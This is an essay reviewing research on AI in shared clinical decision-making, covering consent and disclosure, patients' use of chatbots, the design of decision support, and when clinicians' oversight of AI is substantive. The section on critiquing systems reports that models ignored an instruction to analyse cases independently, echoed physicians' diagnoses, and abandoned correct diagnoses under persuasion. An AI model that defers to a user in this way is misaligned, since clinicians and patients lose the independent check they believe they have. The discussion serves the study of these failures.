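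The argument from materiality goes further, since it implies that silence can invalidate consent. Information is material if a reasonable patient would consider it significant for the decision. Jessica Findley and colleagues argue that the use of AI qualifies because many patients would decide differently if they knew. Hatherley has four replies:

- AI is one influence among many, and doctors don't list the lectures and past patients that shaped their advice. (The comparison comes from the law professor Glenn Cohen.)
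- Patients' reactions can't settle what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but that would not oblige the doctor to come out to them.
- People may distrust algorithms without distrusting doctors who use them.
- Aversion to algorithms is irrational, so a reasonable patient would not share it.

*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) provides experimental evidence that people distrust doctors who use AI. Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians less when they mention AI, study shows* reports that 1,276 US adults viewed mock advertisements for a family doctor. When an advertisement mentioned AI, even for administrative work, people rated the doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic and were less willing to book an appointment. The University of Würzburg cautions that even small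 losses of trust can add up as AI spreads.

This weakens Hatherley's claim that no such aversion had been found, but choosing a stranger from an advertisement is not much like accepting treatment from a doctor one knows. In the focus groups in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and some said they would think more highly of the doctor.

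The reply about irrationality seems the weakest. Avoiding an algorithm is irrational if the algorithm is known to do better than the alternative. But Lunde found that researchers have evaluated hardly any FDA-cleared devices on patient outcomes. A reasonable patient could well want to know that their doctor was relying on a device that hadn't been evaluated this way.

Finally, the argument from autonomy holds that AI that patients aren't told about can bring someone else's values into a shared decision. Besides Watson, Hatherley discusses DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses that aim for good control of blood sugar. Some patients would accept looser control to reduce the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. A diagnostic tool's threshold also involves a value judgement, because a setting that produces fewer false alarms will miss more disease. Hatherley replies that textbooks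 contain values too. Like the critics of value-flexible design, Hatherley expects clinicians to correct for the software's goal, and adds that disclosure doesn't make an opaque system easier to explain.

When doctors skip the conversation about goals, telling patients about the AI could help, provided they are also told what the software is designed to achieve. A patient with diabetes who hears only "We used AI" has nothing to respond to. If she hears that the software is designed to keep blood sugar under tight control, she can say that she is more afraid of passing out from low blood sugar while driving.

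### Disclosure in proportion

Hatherley's larger worry is that hospitals and developers could use disclosure to avoid blame, pointing to the patient's signature after a bad tool has done harm. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) share this worry in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* and argue that consent cannot make it acceptable to use a tool that a doctor has good reason to think is faulty. The health system must establish that the tool is safe, effective and fair before it makes sense to ask whether the patient has a choice to make. A patient can decide whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before a therapy appointment, but neither patients nor clinicians can usually opt out of a sepsis alert built into the hospital's record system.

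The public clearly wants disclosure. In Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), Michelle Mello and colleagues cite surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified. But Mello and colleagues caution that disclosing every tool is impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*.

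Proportionate disclosure is therefore gaining support. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends telling patients when AI meaningfully influences diagnosis, prognosis, treatment or counselling, or when they interact directly with a chatbot, but not asking them to sign a separate form for every background algorithm. The law can be stricter. Italy, for example, requires disclosure whenever clinicians use AI in a patient's care. People still disagree about when patients should be told. In focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists tended to favour notification, while physicians worried about overload and paperwork, and one bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for their choice of suture.

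How much a disclosure tells the patient also matters. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found that disclosure did not greatly reduce satisfaction with messages that AI had drafted. Participants preferred the shortest statement, which said that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". Nobody could learn from that wording that AI wrote the first draft, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a disclosure informs patients.

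### Refusal without an alternative

Suppose a patient objects to AI, and the only hospital she can reach has machine learning built into its MRI scanner. She may have a formal right to refuse, but if she does, she goes without a scan. Spector-Bagdady and London describe a similar problem with the forms that patients sign on arrival, which require them to accept everything or be treated somewhere else. Yu concludes that a right to refuse is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists. The alternative must also be available in time. Waiting four months for a scan without AI would not be much of an option for someone with suspected cancer.

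Providing alternatives to AI everywhere would be expensive. Hatherley notes that hospitals would have to run parallel systems with and without AI, which would take resources from other care and might lead to worse results for patients who opted out. Ploug and Holm suggest that in such cases the right might be limited to demanding less AI.

Contesting a particular result is often more feasible. The hospital needs only a doctor with the time to look at the original images and the authority to change the plan, not a second scanner. The patient also keeps the benefit of the software when it is right. But the doctor has to review the images before the treatment becomes irreversible, and has to look afresh instead of just confirming the first result.

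Many patients, including those who are unconscious or delirious, can't contest anything. Young children depend on their parents, who may disagree with each other or with the doctor. In an emergency, a long discussion about AI could cause harm. Yu adds that unequal digital literacy and access make these rights hardest to use for the patients who might benefit most. Hospitals therefore can't rely on patients to catch errors that clinicians miss.

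### What patients say they want

Patients seem to care more about AI the more it influences the decision. Maris, Koçar and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, interviewed 24 people with heart conditions or implanted defibrillators in Germany and the Netherlands. Most saw software that only improved a risk estimate as the doctor's business. All rejected a scenario in which AI replaced the doctor entirely. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient likened AI to a plumber's tools, which he wouldn't ask about. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

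*Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy* (Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey, conducted in July and August 2023, of 1,237 people recruited equally across six continents. According to the abstract, 92.3% of patients "emphasized the need for endoscopist oversight", but the statement they agreed with was that the physician should always remain responsible for the decision, even when AI assists. Someone could agree with this just because they want a person to answer for mistakes, whether or not that person catches any.

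The sample is also unusual for a survey of patients, since only about a quarter had ever been gastroenterology patients and more than half were 30 or younger. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the others, which is mildly reassuring. But even unanimous support among patients for having an endoscopist oversee the software would not show that endoscopists notice when it is wrong.

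Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, found the same trust in doctors among people with much more at stake. They conducted 36 interviews with transplant patients at one German centre, and a spouse or other supporter joined 21 of them. The software estimates the risk of losing the transplanted kidney within 360 days. In 30 interviews (83%), participants trusted their physician more than the software with final decisions, and nobody trusted the software more. In 31 (86%), participants felt they didn't know enough about how the software worked.

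Sassi and colleagues point out that patients who don't understand a risk estimate may feel unable to question it, so they may rely on a check they can't judge. Some wanted a more active role. One supporter hoped to look at the screen with the doctor and see what data the system held about the patient, which might reveal a wrong entry. Sassi and colleagues propose an "AI package leaflet" that would set out the system's purpose, data and limitations, how well it works for particular groups and who is accountable. This would give patients something specific to ask about, but it is still only a proposal.

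Patients also doubt there would be time to ask. For *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care* (2026), Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with at least two long-term conditions, most of them over 60, in early 2024. Participants discussed a fictional patient who needed an antidepressant and a mock-up of software that predicted how each drug would affect her other illnesses. Many liked the software. Participants also asked where the data came from, whether drug companies had influenced it and whether the real aim was to save money. Several wondered how a general practitioner (GP) could cover the material in a ten-minute appointment, and some suggested longer appointments or sending the material in advance. A 71-year-old man asked whether doctors would feel under pressure to conform to the algorithm.

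These were good questions, but the mock-up was a static PDF and nobody had used the tool in a real consultation. The interviews therefore can't show whether patients would ask their own GP questions like these, or what would happen if they did.

### Patients who arrive with a chatbot's answer

Many patients now consult an AI system before they see a doctor, which can help them take part in decisions about their care. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, some participants used chatbots to prepare for consultations and decide what to ask. But some didn't tell their doctors where their information came from, because they feared rejection or didn't want to seem disrespectful. One man with stomach cancer who did tell his doctor said the doctor threw the paper down in front of him and told him to let ChatGPT examine him. Another patient's doctor responded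 positively and admitted to using such tools too.

When patients hide that a chatbot prompted a worry or firm preference, their doctor may not think to correct the underlying claim. Patients may also find the claim hard to doubt. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) cites emerging evidence that patients can mistake a confident tone for accuracy. A chatbot can help a patient spot a doctor's mistake, but it can also persuade them to reject good advice.

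Doctors say that consultations are more work when patients bring health information from AI. In *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, Almalki and AlMubarak (2026) surveyed 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia in January and February 2026. Two-thirds had seen patients who used AI for health information in the previous six months. Of these 262 physicians, 79.4% agreed that they spent more time when patients brought them this information, and 65.7% agreed that it made clinical decisions harder. About three-quarters said they discussed the information with the patient.

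The survey recruited doctors through social media and measured their impressions, not the length of consultations or the quality of decisions. Extra time also isn't necessarily wasted, since a doctor might spend it correcting a false belief or discussing an option that would not otherwise have come up.

A chatbot supplied by the hospital may work differently from one a patient uses privately on their phone, where the doctor doesn't see the conversation. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Conversational Agents to Improve Patient Experience* describes a Chinese system that questions patients before the visit and sends the doctor a structured report. Users rated their experience with physicians 7.51% higher on average than non-users did, but the study was cross-sectional, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

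In *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, 19 survey respondents wrote that a chatbot helped them decide whether to seek treatment and how urgent their condition was. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone who then doesn't seek treatment, no clinician gets a chance to notice the mistake. Hutnyan (2026) writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that we know "next to nothing" about patients who use AI on their own.

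*Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* recommends that clinicians invite patients to share what a chatbot told them, but not require them to. Clinicians can discuss the answer without endorsing it. A GP could ask, "Have you looked this up anywhere, including with AI?", and then go through the chatbot's answer with the patient's record open.

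## Forms of AI support, from showing information to asking for sign-off

A GP who reviews a patient's chatbot answer is checking text the clinic didn't request. When a hospital supplies the software, the software's designers choose what the clinician sees and whether it appears before or after the clinician forms an opinion. The clinician's work differs between the resulting arrangements, although people describe them all as using AI "as a tool".

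Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, distinguish three levels of AI involvement. Under autonomy, the human is on or out of the loop. Under assistance, a human in the loop accepts or rejects the software's output. Under augmentation, the clinician does the task and the software supports their reasoning, for example by setting out several treatments with their advantages and drawbacks. They argue that most "decision support" doesn't genuinely support decisions, because it gives clinicians finished conclusions that compete with their own judgement.

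Sokol and colleagues' argument is strongest for preference-sensitive decisions, where a confident recommendation may stop people from looking for alternatives. However, they did not test the argument in an experiment.

### Six ways to divide the work

The UK's Shared CAIRE project (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) tried out several arrangements with practising clinicians. Lawton, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*. The title refers to their main worry, that clinicians will refuse to use tools that burden them. They defined six models of support, the first of which was a baseline without AI.

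| Model | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | Nothing | Talks with the patient and decides with them |
| 2. Prevalent | Recommends a treatment based on the electronic record | Talks with the patient, then accepts or replaces the recommendation |
| 3. No recommendation | Picks out relevant facts, risks and predictions | Interprets these and decides with the patient |
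| 4. Recommendation with information | Provides both the information and a recommendation | Weighs both and decides with the patient |
| 5. Conversational efficiency | Talks with the patient and agrees on a decision | Signs off, or rejects the decision and arranges a consultation |
| 6. Conversational quality | Talks with the patient, then passes on the conversation, background information and a recommendation | Reads these and talks with the patient before a decision is made |

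A clinician using Model 3 still has to work out what the figures mean for the patient. With Model 2, the clinician gets an answer but has to guess the reasons for it. Model 5 requires the least work but also leaves the clinician with the least information for checking the decision, because the clinician signs off without having met the patient to discuss it.

The project tested these models in simulated consultations about two decisions: whether to start a patient with diabetes on insulin, and whether to advise a pregnant woman to have a caesarean. Actors played the patients. The AI was a mock-up inside a realistic patient record, and the researchers had written its output in advance so they could control when it was wrong. Each decision had three scenarios. In the first, the AI's advice agreed with clinical guidance, and in the second it contradicted the guidance. In the third, the right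 course was unclear, but the AI oversimplified the case and offered only one option.

The 21 clinicians ranged from specialty trainees with two years' experience to consultants. Each worked through three scenarios in two hours, using three of the six models, which were assigned more or less at random. The researchers interviewed them after each scenario and again at the end. The actors also completed surveys, and independent clinicians reviewed transcripts to judge whether the decisions were acceptable.

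### How the clinicians reacted

Clinicians generally preferred Model 3. They liked having figures they knew roughly but couldn't recall exactly, and some showed them to the patient. Several expected to save time looking up guidelines. Clinicians also asked where the numbers came from, which a list of statistics alone doesn't show.

Recommendations caused more trouble, especially when the clinician disagreed with them. In one obstetric scenario, the AI favoured a vaginal birth even though the patient had a vertical scar from an earlier birth at 26 weeks, which makes a vaginal birth unsafe. A doctor using Model 2 kept wondering whether she was on the wrong track. Adding information, as Model 4 does, didn't remove the discomfort. A doctor who disagreed with its advice for a pregnant woman with abnormal blood sugar felt they must be missing something. Another rejected the AI's advice for the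 patient with the scar and decided not to tell her about it.

Clinicians also complained that recommendations left out what the patient cared about. One said that Model 4 did not account for a woman's trauma from her previous delivery, which was an important reason to consider a caesarean. McDougall saw the same problem in Watson, and here it arose during the consultation.

With Model 5, every clinician chose to see the patient instead of signing off, so the model saved no consultations. One obstetric doctor wanted more information before agreeing, and found it hard that the patient already seemed to have decided with the AI. Clinicians in a real clinic with a long waiting list might sign off more readily than volunteers in a simulation who knew researchers were watching.

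Model 6 gave clinicians a conversation to read before they saw the patient, but some found it wordy and had to search it for anything useful. The model could also commit the patient to a plan too early. In the scenario with the pregnant woman, the AI had wrongly settled on insulin, and one doctor said this would mean having to backtrack in front of the patient.

Lawton and colleagues use "algorithmic deference" to mean following an AI recommendation even when it seems second-best. It differs from automation bias because clinicians may not believe the advice at all, and may follow it only because they fear having to justify refusing it if the patient is harmed. All the clinicians thought they would be liable for harm, and Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", taking the blame for faults beyond their control.

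Some of the evidence for this pressure is ambiguous. One doctor felt pushed to start insulin for a lorry driver and would have been more comfortable continuing with lifestyle changes. Another was bewildered by the AI's advice for the same patient and lost confidence. But in this scenario the AI agreed with clinical guidance. A tool that makes a doctor uncomfortable about departing from guidance may be working as intended, so we can't judge from stress alone whether a recommendation was harmful.

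Doctors were not always comfortable with Model 3. One reported feeling guilty and exposed when disagreeing with the AI in a scenario that the white paper labels Model 3, even though Model 3 was not supposed to recommend anything. Another felt like a mere "vessel" for the facts in consultations that used Models 3 and 6.

### What the project can and can't support

The peer reviewers assessed 81 transcripts, some of them more than once. (The white paper gives the number of reviewers as both 27 and 28.) They agreed with 73% of the outcomes and rated 10% of the consultations below expectations. These figures combine all six models and all the scenarios. The white paper doesn't report how often clinicians followed the wrong advice under each model, so we can't tell which model helps them catch errors. Each clinician tried only half of the models, so their preferences aren't a full ranking.

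The project therefore provides good evidence about how the arrangements feel to clinicians but little about how safe they are. Its first two recommendations, which rest largely on preferences and law, are that AI tools should give clinicians information rather than recommendations, at least until the UK reforms product liability so that developers share responsibility. Lawton and colleagues warn that an information tool can become a recommender in practice. For example, a hospital might link a diagnostic program to a protocol that requires a particular treatment for each diagnosis.

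They also recommend that companies train clinicians in a tool's purpose, data and limits, and that nobody treat the AI as a senior colleague. Developers should design tools with the people who will use them and find the right amount of information to show. They would let clinicians decide whether to tell patients about an AI tool, with guidance on critical cases where patients should always be told. The actors reported that in 41 of 53 consultations the clinician had not told them about an AI tool. Most didn't mind, but a few wondered what else they hadn't been told.

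Other studies suggest that information and recommendations are hard to keep separate. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerned time-critical emergencies, some clinicians found risk levels hard to interpret without a recommendation. One said that after seeing "medium risk" they would still ask whether the treatment was recommended. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a clinician compared a patient's predicted risk with and without diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, and concluded that the AI was suggesting diuretics. When the predictions for two options were similar, though, some clinicians concluded that neither was clearly better, which is useful to know before asking the patient.

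*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared three forms of AI advice. Physicians saw one recommended treatment, a list of options to consider or a list of options to avoid. Those given a recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those given options to avoid. Physicians who always followed the recommendations would have done poorly. This suggests that physicians were able to reject some of the bad ones, perhaps because a specific proposal is easier to dispute than a list.

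None of the three groups did significantly better or worse than physicians without AI, and a list of options to avoid isn't the same as the statistics in Model 3. But the result gives hospitals reason to be cautious about assuming that clinicians decide better when the software doesn't recommend an option.

### Who gives an opinion first

The arrangements can also differ in their order. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used a version of GPT-4, an OpenAI large language model that newer models have since overtaken. The researchers instructed the model to analyse each case independently, then compare its diagnoses with the physician's, point out where they disagreed and comment on both.

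In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then gave their answers to the model and could revise them. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders scored each answer on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, the final diagnosis and the next steps, without knowing where the answer came from.

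The average scores were 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with ordinary resources. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group. The AI by itself averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%, which seems to be the median). This was not significantly different from either AI group, so there is no sign that physicians and AI together did better than the AI alone.

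The 75% came from the AI-second physicians' own first answers, not from a separate control group. Since no group reconsidered its answers without AI, some of the improvement from 75% to 82% may have come from thinking about the case again. The comparison with the AI-first group doesn't have this problem.

When physicians consulted the AI for a second opinion after giving their own answer, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

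Everett and colleagues attribute the benefit to their collaborative design, because an earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot found no significant improvement. They may be right, but about 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial.

The trial can't show what would happen with real patients, as Everett and colleagues acknowledge. The written cases already contained the medical history, examination findings and test results. In a clinic, someone has to ask the right questions and notice the relevant signs before there is anything to type in. No patient was involved to say which risks they would accept, so the trial measured diagnosis, not shared decisions. The researchers also didn't plant wrong advice, so the scores don't measure how often the physicians would have caught it.

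### Proposing a plan or criticizing one

Most recommenders propose their own plan, but a critiquing system prompts the clinician for a plan and comments on it. The idea dates back to at least 1983. Everett and colleagues cite two papers from that year, one on ATTENDING, a program that critiqued a physician's management plan.

A proposal can include something the clinician would never have considered, and it arrives early enough to influence which tests they order. This may be why the AI-first group did better on next steps. But the clinician may also settle on the AI's answer without forming their own. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

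When the AI critiques a plan, the clinician has to commit to a view first, which can then be compared with the AI's. Critiquing also suits preference-sensitive decisions better, at least in principle. The clinician and patient can choose the operation the patient wants, and the software can then check for a dangerous drug interaction or a missed test without ranking the operations. But the software can only use what the clinician has recorded. The clinician may also take the absence of criticism as approval and make an omission error by missing a problem the software overlooked.

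Clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya use a system called AI Consult, which reads the notes that clinical officers type during a visit and responds automatically, with a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often see patients without a doctor. One of them told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, after an active effort to get them to use it.

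A randomized trial of almost the same tool had less impressive results. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool as more appropriate, but they relied on notes written with the AI's help, and the notes may have improved more than the care.

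The trial also shows that clinicians often don't fully follow a good critique. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%. But the trial compared AI Consult with no AI, so we don't know whether clinicians would have followed a proposal more often than a critique.

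Another weakness of critiquing is that the AI can anchor on the clinician's answers. In the tool-to-teammate trial, the model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but it often didn't. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases. The model's supposedly independent list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given that physician's answers, but in only 3% when it hadn't. The physician may then think that a second opinion has confirmed the diagnosis, when the model has mostly repeated it.

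Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how clinicians' reasoning affects AI diagnoses, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. When given an expert's reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though some of this gain probably came from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. When given reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis, they included it 5.4 points less often. The rate for GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult in the Kenyan trial, fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. An AI meant to catch a clinician's mistakes may therefore be least reliable when the clinician has made one.

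Making a model less likely to change its diagnosis is only a partial solution. When GPT-4o had the right diagnosis and received a plausible argument for a wrong one, it switched in 97% of simulations. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length before answering switched in only about 6% or 7%. But when those versions were wrong and received an argument for the right diagnosis, they switched only about 27% of the time, whereas GPT-4o always did. Adding a statement that the clinician wasn't confident worked better. In the three models tested, it recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning.

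If a model easily conforms to the clinician's opinion, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's opinion before entering the clinician's. But a clinician who reads the AI's opinion straight away may anchor on it. A hospital could avoid both problems by running the AI on the case without the clinician's plan and hiding the result until the clinician has written down a plan. The tool-to-teammate trial was designed to get this kind of independence, but its AI-second physicians pasted their answers into the same conversation as the case. AI Consult doesn't separate the two opinions either, because it takes in everything the clinician types, including the diagnosis it is supposed to check.

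## The conditions that make oversight substantive

Oversight is substantive when a clinician's review can detect a wrong AI output and stop or change its effect on the patient. Hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has written down a plan would help keep the two opinions independent, but that alone would not make oversight substantive. If review seldom changes the outcome when the AI is wrong, the oversight is only nominal. Hospital records may not show the difference, because they list a clinician's name beside every output either way.

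In *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a 2026 *npj Digital Medicine* commentary from the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued that clinicians' judgement protects patients only under four conditions. They wrote that clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to provide for all four from the time they buy the software until they retire it, rather than depend on individual vigilance.

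### What the conditions look like in a clinic

Suppose two emergency departments use the same software to flag bleeding on head scans. Doctors in the first know which patients the developer tested it on, which kinds of bleed it tends to miss and how often it has been wrong in their own hospital, so they know where to check most carefully. The second department gives its staff an hour's training on where to click and records that they are qualified to oversee the software, even though they may operate it perfectly without knowing when to doubt it.

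Doctors need these facts, but they don't need to understand the mathematics. The facts can be hard to get. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, cite a review of 1,012 FDA device summaries in which the average transparency score was 3.3 out of 17. A hospital can demand more information when it signs the contract. *The contractual vacuum*, an article on how public bodies buy AI, argues that a reviewer without the contractual right or technical means to understand an output isn't exercising oversight in any substantial sense. AMIA wants developers to disclose the source and characteristics of the training data, and to list indications and contraindications as drug labels do.

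Whether reviewers have enough time depends mostly on the schedule. If a proper check takes six minutes, a radiologist can review 40 scans in a four-hour session. A clinic that books 60 because the vendor promised faster reading leaves only four minutes for each scan, even if its written policy requires careful review of every one.

Authority can be weak even when the clinician has the final say. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient, justifying the lack of a biopsy and risking liability if the tool turns out to be right.

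A clinic that gives this endocrinologist real authority might let her record her reason for an override in one line, offer her a second opinion from a colleague and support her if a reasonable decision turns out badly. Another clinic might have the same override button but require a written report for every override and none for an acceptance. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn that people who must file a report after overriding a system may hesitate to override it if they think they can't explain their decision well.

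Clinicians must also be able to intervene in practice. For example, two clinics might use software that renews repeat prescriptions. In one, a doctor's rejection stops the order before it reaches the pharmacy. In the other, the software sends its renewals at noon and the doctor reviews them in the evening, when some patients have already collected their tablets. Sterz and colleagues would call the second doctor's reject button a "pseudo-option", because it only seems to influence what happens. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that a clinician must be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable, since a clinic can't switch off software it can't work without.

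Intervening is harder with agentic AI, which carries out several steps by itself. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* suggests that clinicians may need to know what the system has already done, what it will do next and when they can stop it. Rejecting a step may not be enough. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems manage recorded cases step by step, identified the first error in each, and let the same system continue after different kinds of feedback. Only telling the system to reconsider resolved 24.8% of 150 such errors, while a correction that gave the problem, the right action and the reason resolved 73.6%.

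After a correction, 30.2% of runs introduced a new potentially unsafe decision, compared with 19.7% after a rejection alone. The systems included several small models, so the best current models may recover better. Still, a clinician who corrects an agent should probably check its next few steps.

### The person and the organisation

Sterz and colleagues also set out four conditions, but for human oversight of high-risk AI in general. The person must have causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Authority and the ability to intervene belong under causal power, and knowledge under epistemic access. Time affects both causal power and epistemic access, because a rushed reviewer may notice a problem too late or not at all.

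The medical list has no direct equivalent of self-control or fitting intentions. A surgeon with training, time, full authority and a working stop button may still fail to concentrate after a night on call. A doctor whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed may prefer not to find problems. *Beyond Automation* adds a related condition, that clinicians need the independence to challenge an output. Hospitals influence all this through rotas and pay, so these failings are not purely personal.

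Sterz and colleagues argue that their first three conditions are also the conditions for being morally responsible for preventing a risk. A hospital therefore can't fairly blame a doctor for the result if it gives the doctor no time to check the software's output and no way to stop the software. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may work differently.

Their account focuses on the person who oversees the AI. AMIA's four loops show how much of that person's work depends on others. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help design the tool and keep refining it through feedback. The clinical loop covers who receives an output, how the software presents it, and the clinician's decision to accept or override it. The governance loop determines which tools the hospital uses, on what evidence, and with what trade-offs. The learning loop covers monitoring, updates, and who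 is responsible when the model changes.

A doctor in the clinical loop can't supply the four conditions alone. Someone in the governance loop has to approve the schedule that gives her six minutes per scan. She has to learn about local errors from the learning loop, because a doctor reading one scan at a time wouldn't easily notice that the software's miss rate had doubled since the hospital replaced its scanner. AMIA concludes that "clinician checks output" is not enough.

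*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance types. In its radiology example, a radiologist corrects one report, while the clinical lead suspends the software for the affected patient group.

These schemes are useful for finding gaps in responsibility, but they don't establish how well any arrangement works. AMIA calls its *Policy Summit Pre-Reads* a draft framework for discussion at its 2026 summit. Sterz and colleagues leave open how effective oversight must be in a given setting.

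### When review adds more errors than it removes

Some simple arithmetic shows how the four conditions combine. Suppose clinicians review *N* outputs, and let:

- *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong;
- *d* be the probability that a clinician detects a wrong output;
- *a* be the probability that a clinician who detects an error acts on it;
- *i* be the probability that the action works and the patient gets the right result;
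- *f* be the probability that a clinician wrongly overrides a correct output, which gives the patient a wrong result.

Knowledge and time mainly affect *d* and *f*, authority affects *a*, and the practical ability to intervene affects *i*.

The AI produces *Ne* wrong outputs. Review fixes one only if the clinician detects it, acts and succeeds, which happens with probability *d·a·i*. So *Ne*(1 − *d·a·i*) wrong outputs remain. Clinicians also spoil a share *f* of the *N*(1 − *e*) correct outputs. The total number of wrong results after review is therefore:

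*N*[*e*(1 − *d·a·i*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

In an example with 1,000 outputs, *d* = 0.6, *a* = 0.8, *i* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.02. The product of *d*, *a* and *i* is 0.432, so a clinic whose doctors notice 60% of errors fixes only about 43% of all errors.

| AI error rate | Wrong before review | Errors left after review | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 113.60 | 16.00 | 129.60 |
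| 5% | 50 | 28.40 | 19.00 | 47.40 |
| 1% | 10 | 5.68 | 19.80 | 25.48 |

If the AI has an error rate of 5%, clinicians' review reduces the number of wrong results per 1,000 outputs from 50 to about 47. If the error rate is 1%, review increases the number from 10 to about 25, because clinicians correct about four of the 10 wrong outputs but change nearly 20 of the 990 correct ones to wrong ones.

Review reduces the number of wrong results only when *e·d·a·i* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With these values, the AI's error rate must be above about 4.4%. At an error rate of 1%, review would help only if clinicians wrongly overrode fewer than about one in 230 correct outputs.

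These figures are hypothetical, but the share of errors that gets through (57%) is not unrealistic. Chen and colleagues cite a real-world deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations (58%) reached the final clinical documentation.

### What changes when the assumptions do

The calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful. At an error rate of 1%, review adds about 4.6 wrong results for each one it removes, so it is worthwhile only if the errors it removes are, on average, more than about 4.6 times as harmful as those it adds. If the software clears head scans that show no bleed, a doctor who wrongly overrides it might order an unnecessary second scan, while a bleed the software missed could kill the patient, so review would easily be justified. But if the software flags bleeds and doctors sometimes dismiss correct warnings, the errors that review adds could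 be the fatal ones.

Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for checking financial documents that accounts for this. Under the rule, review is worthwhile when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the probability that an output is correct, *r* is the probability that an error remains after review, *c* is the cost of a review, and *L* is the cost of an error.

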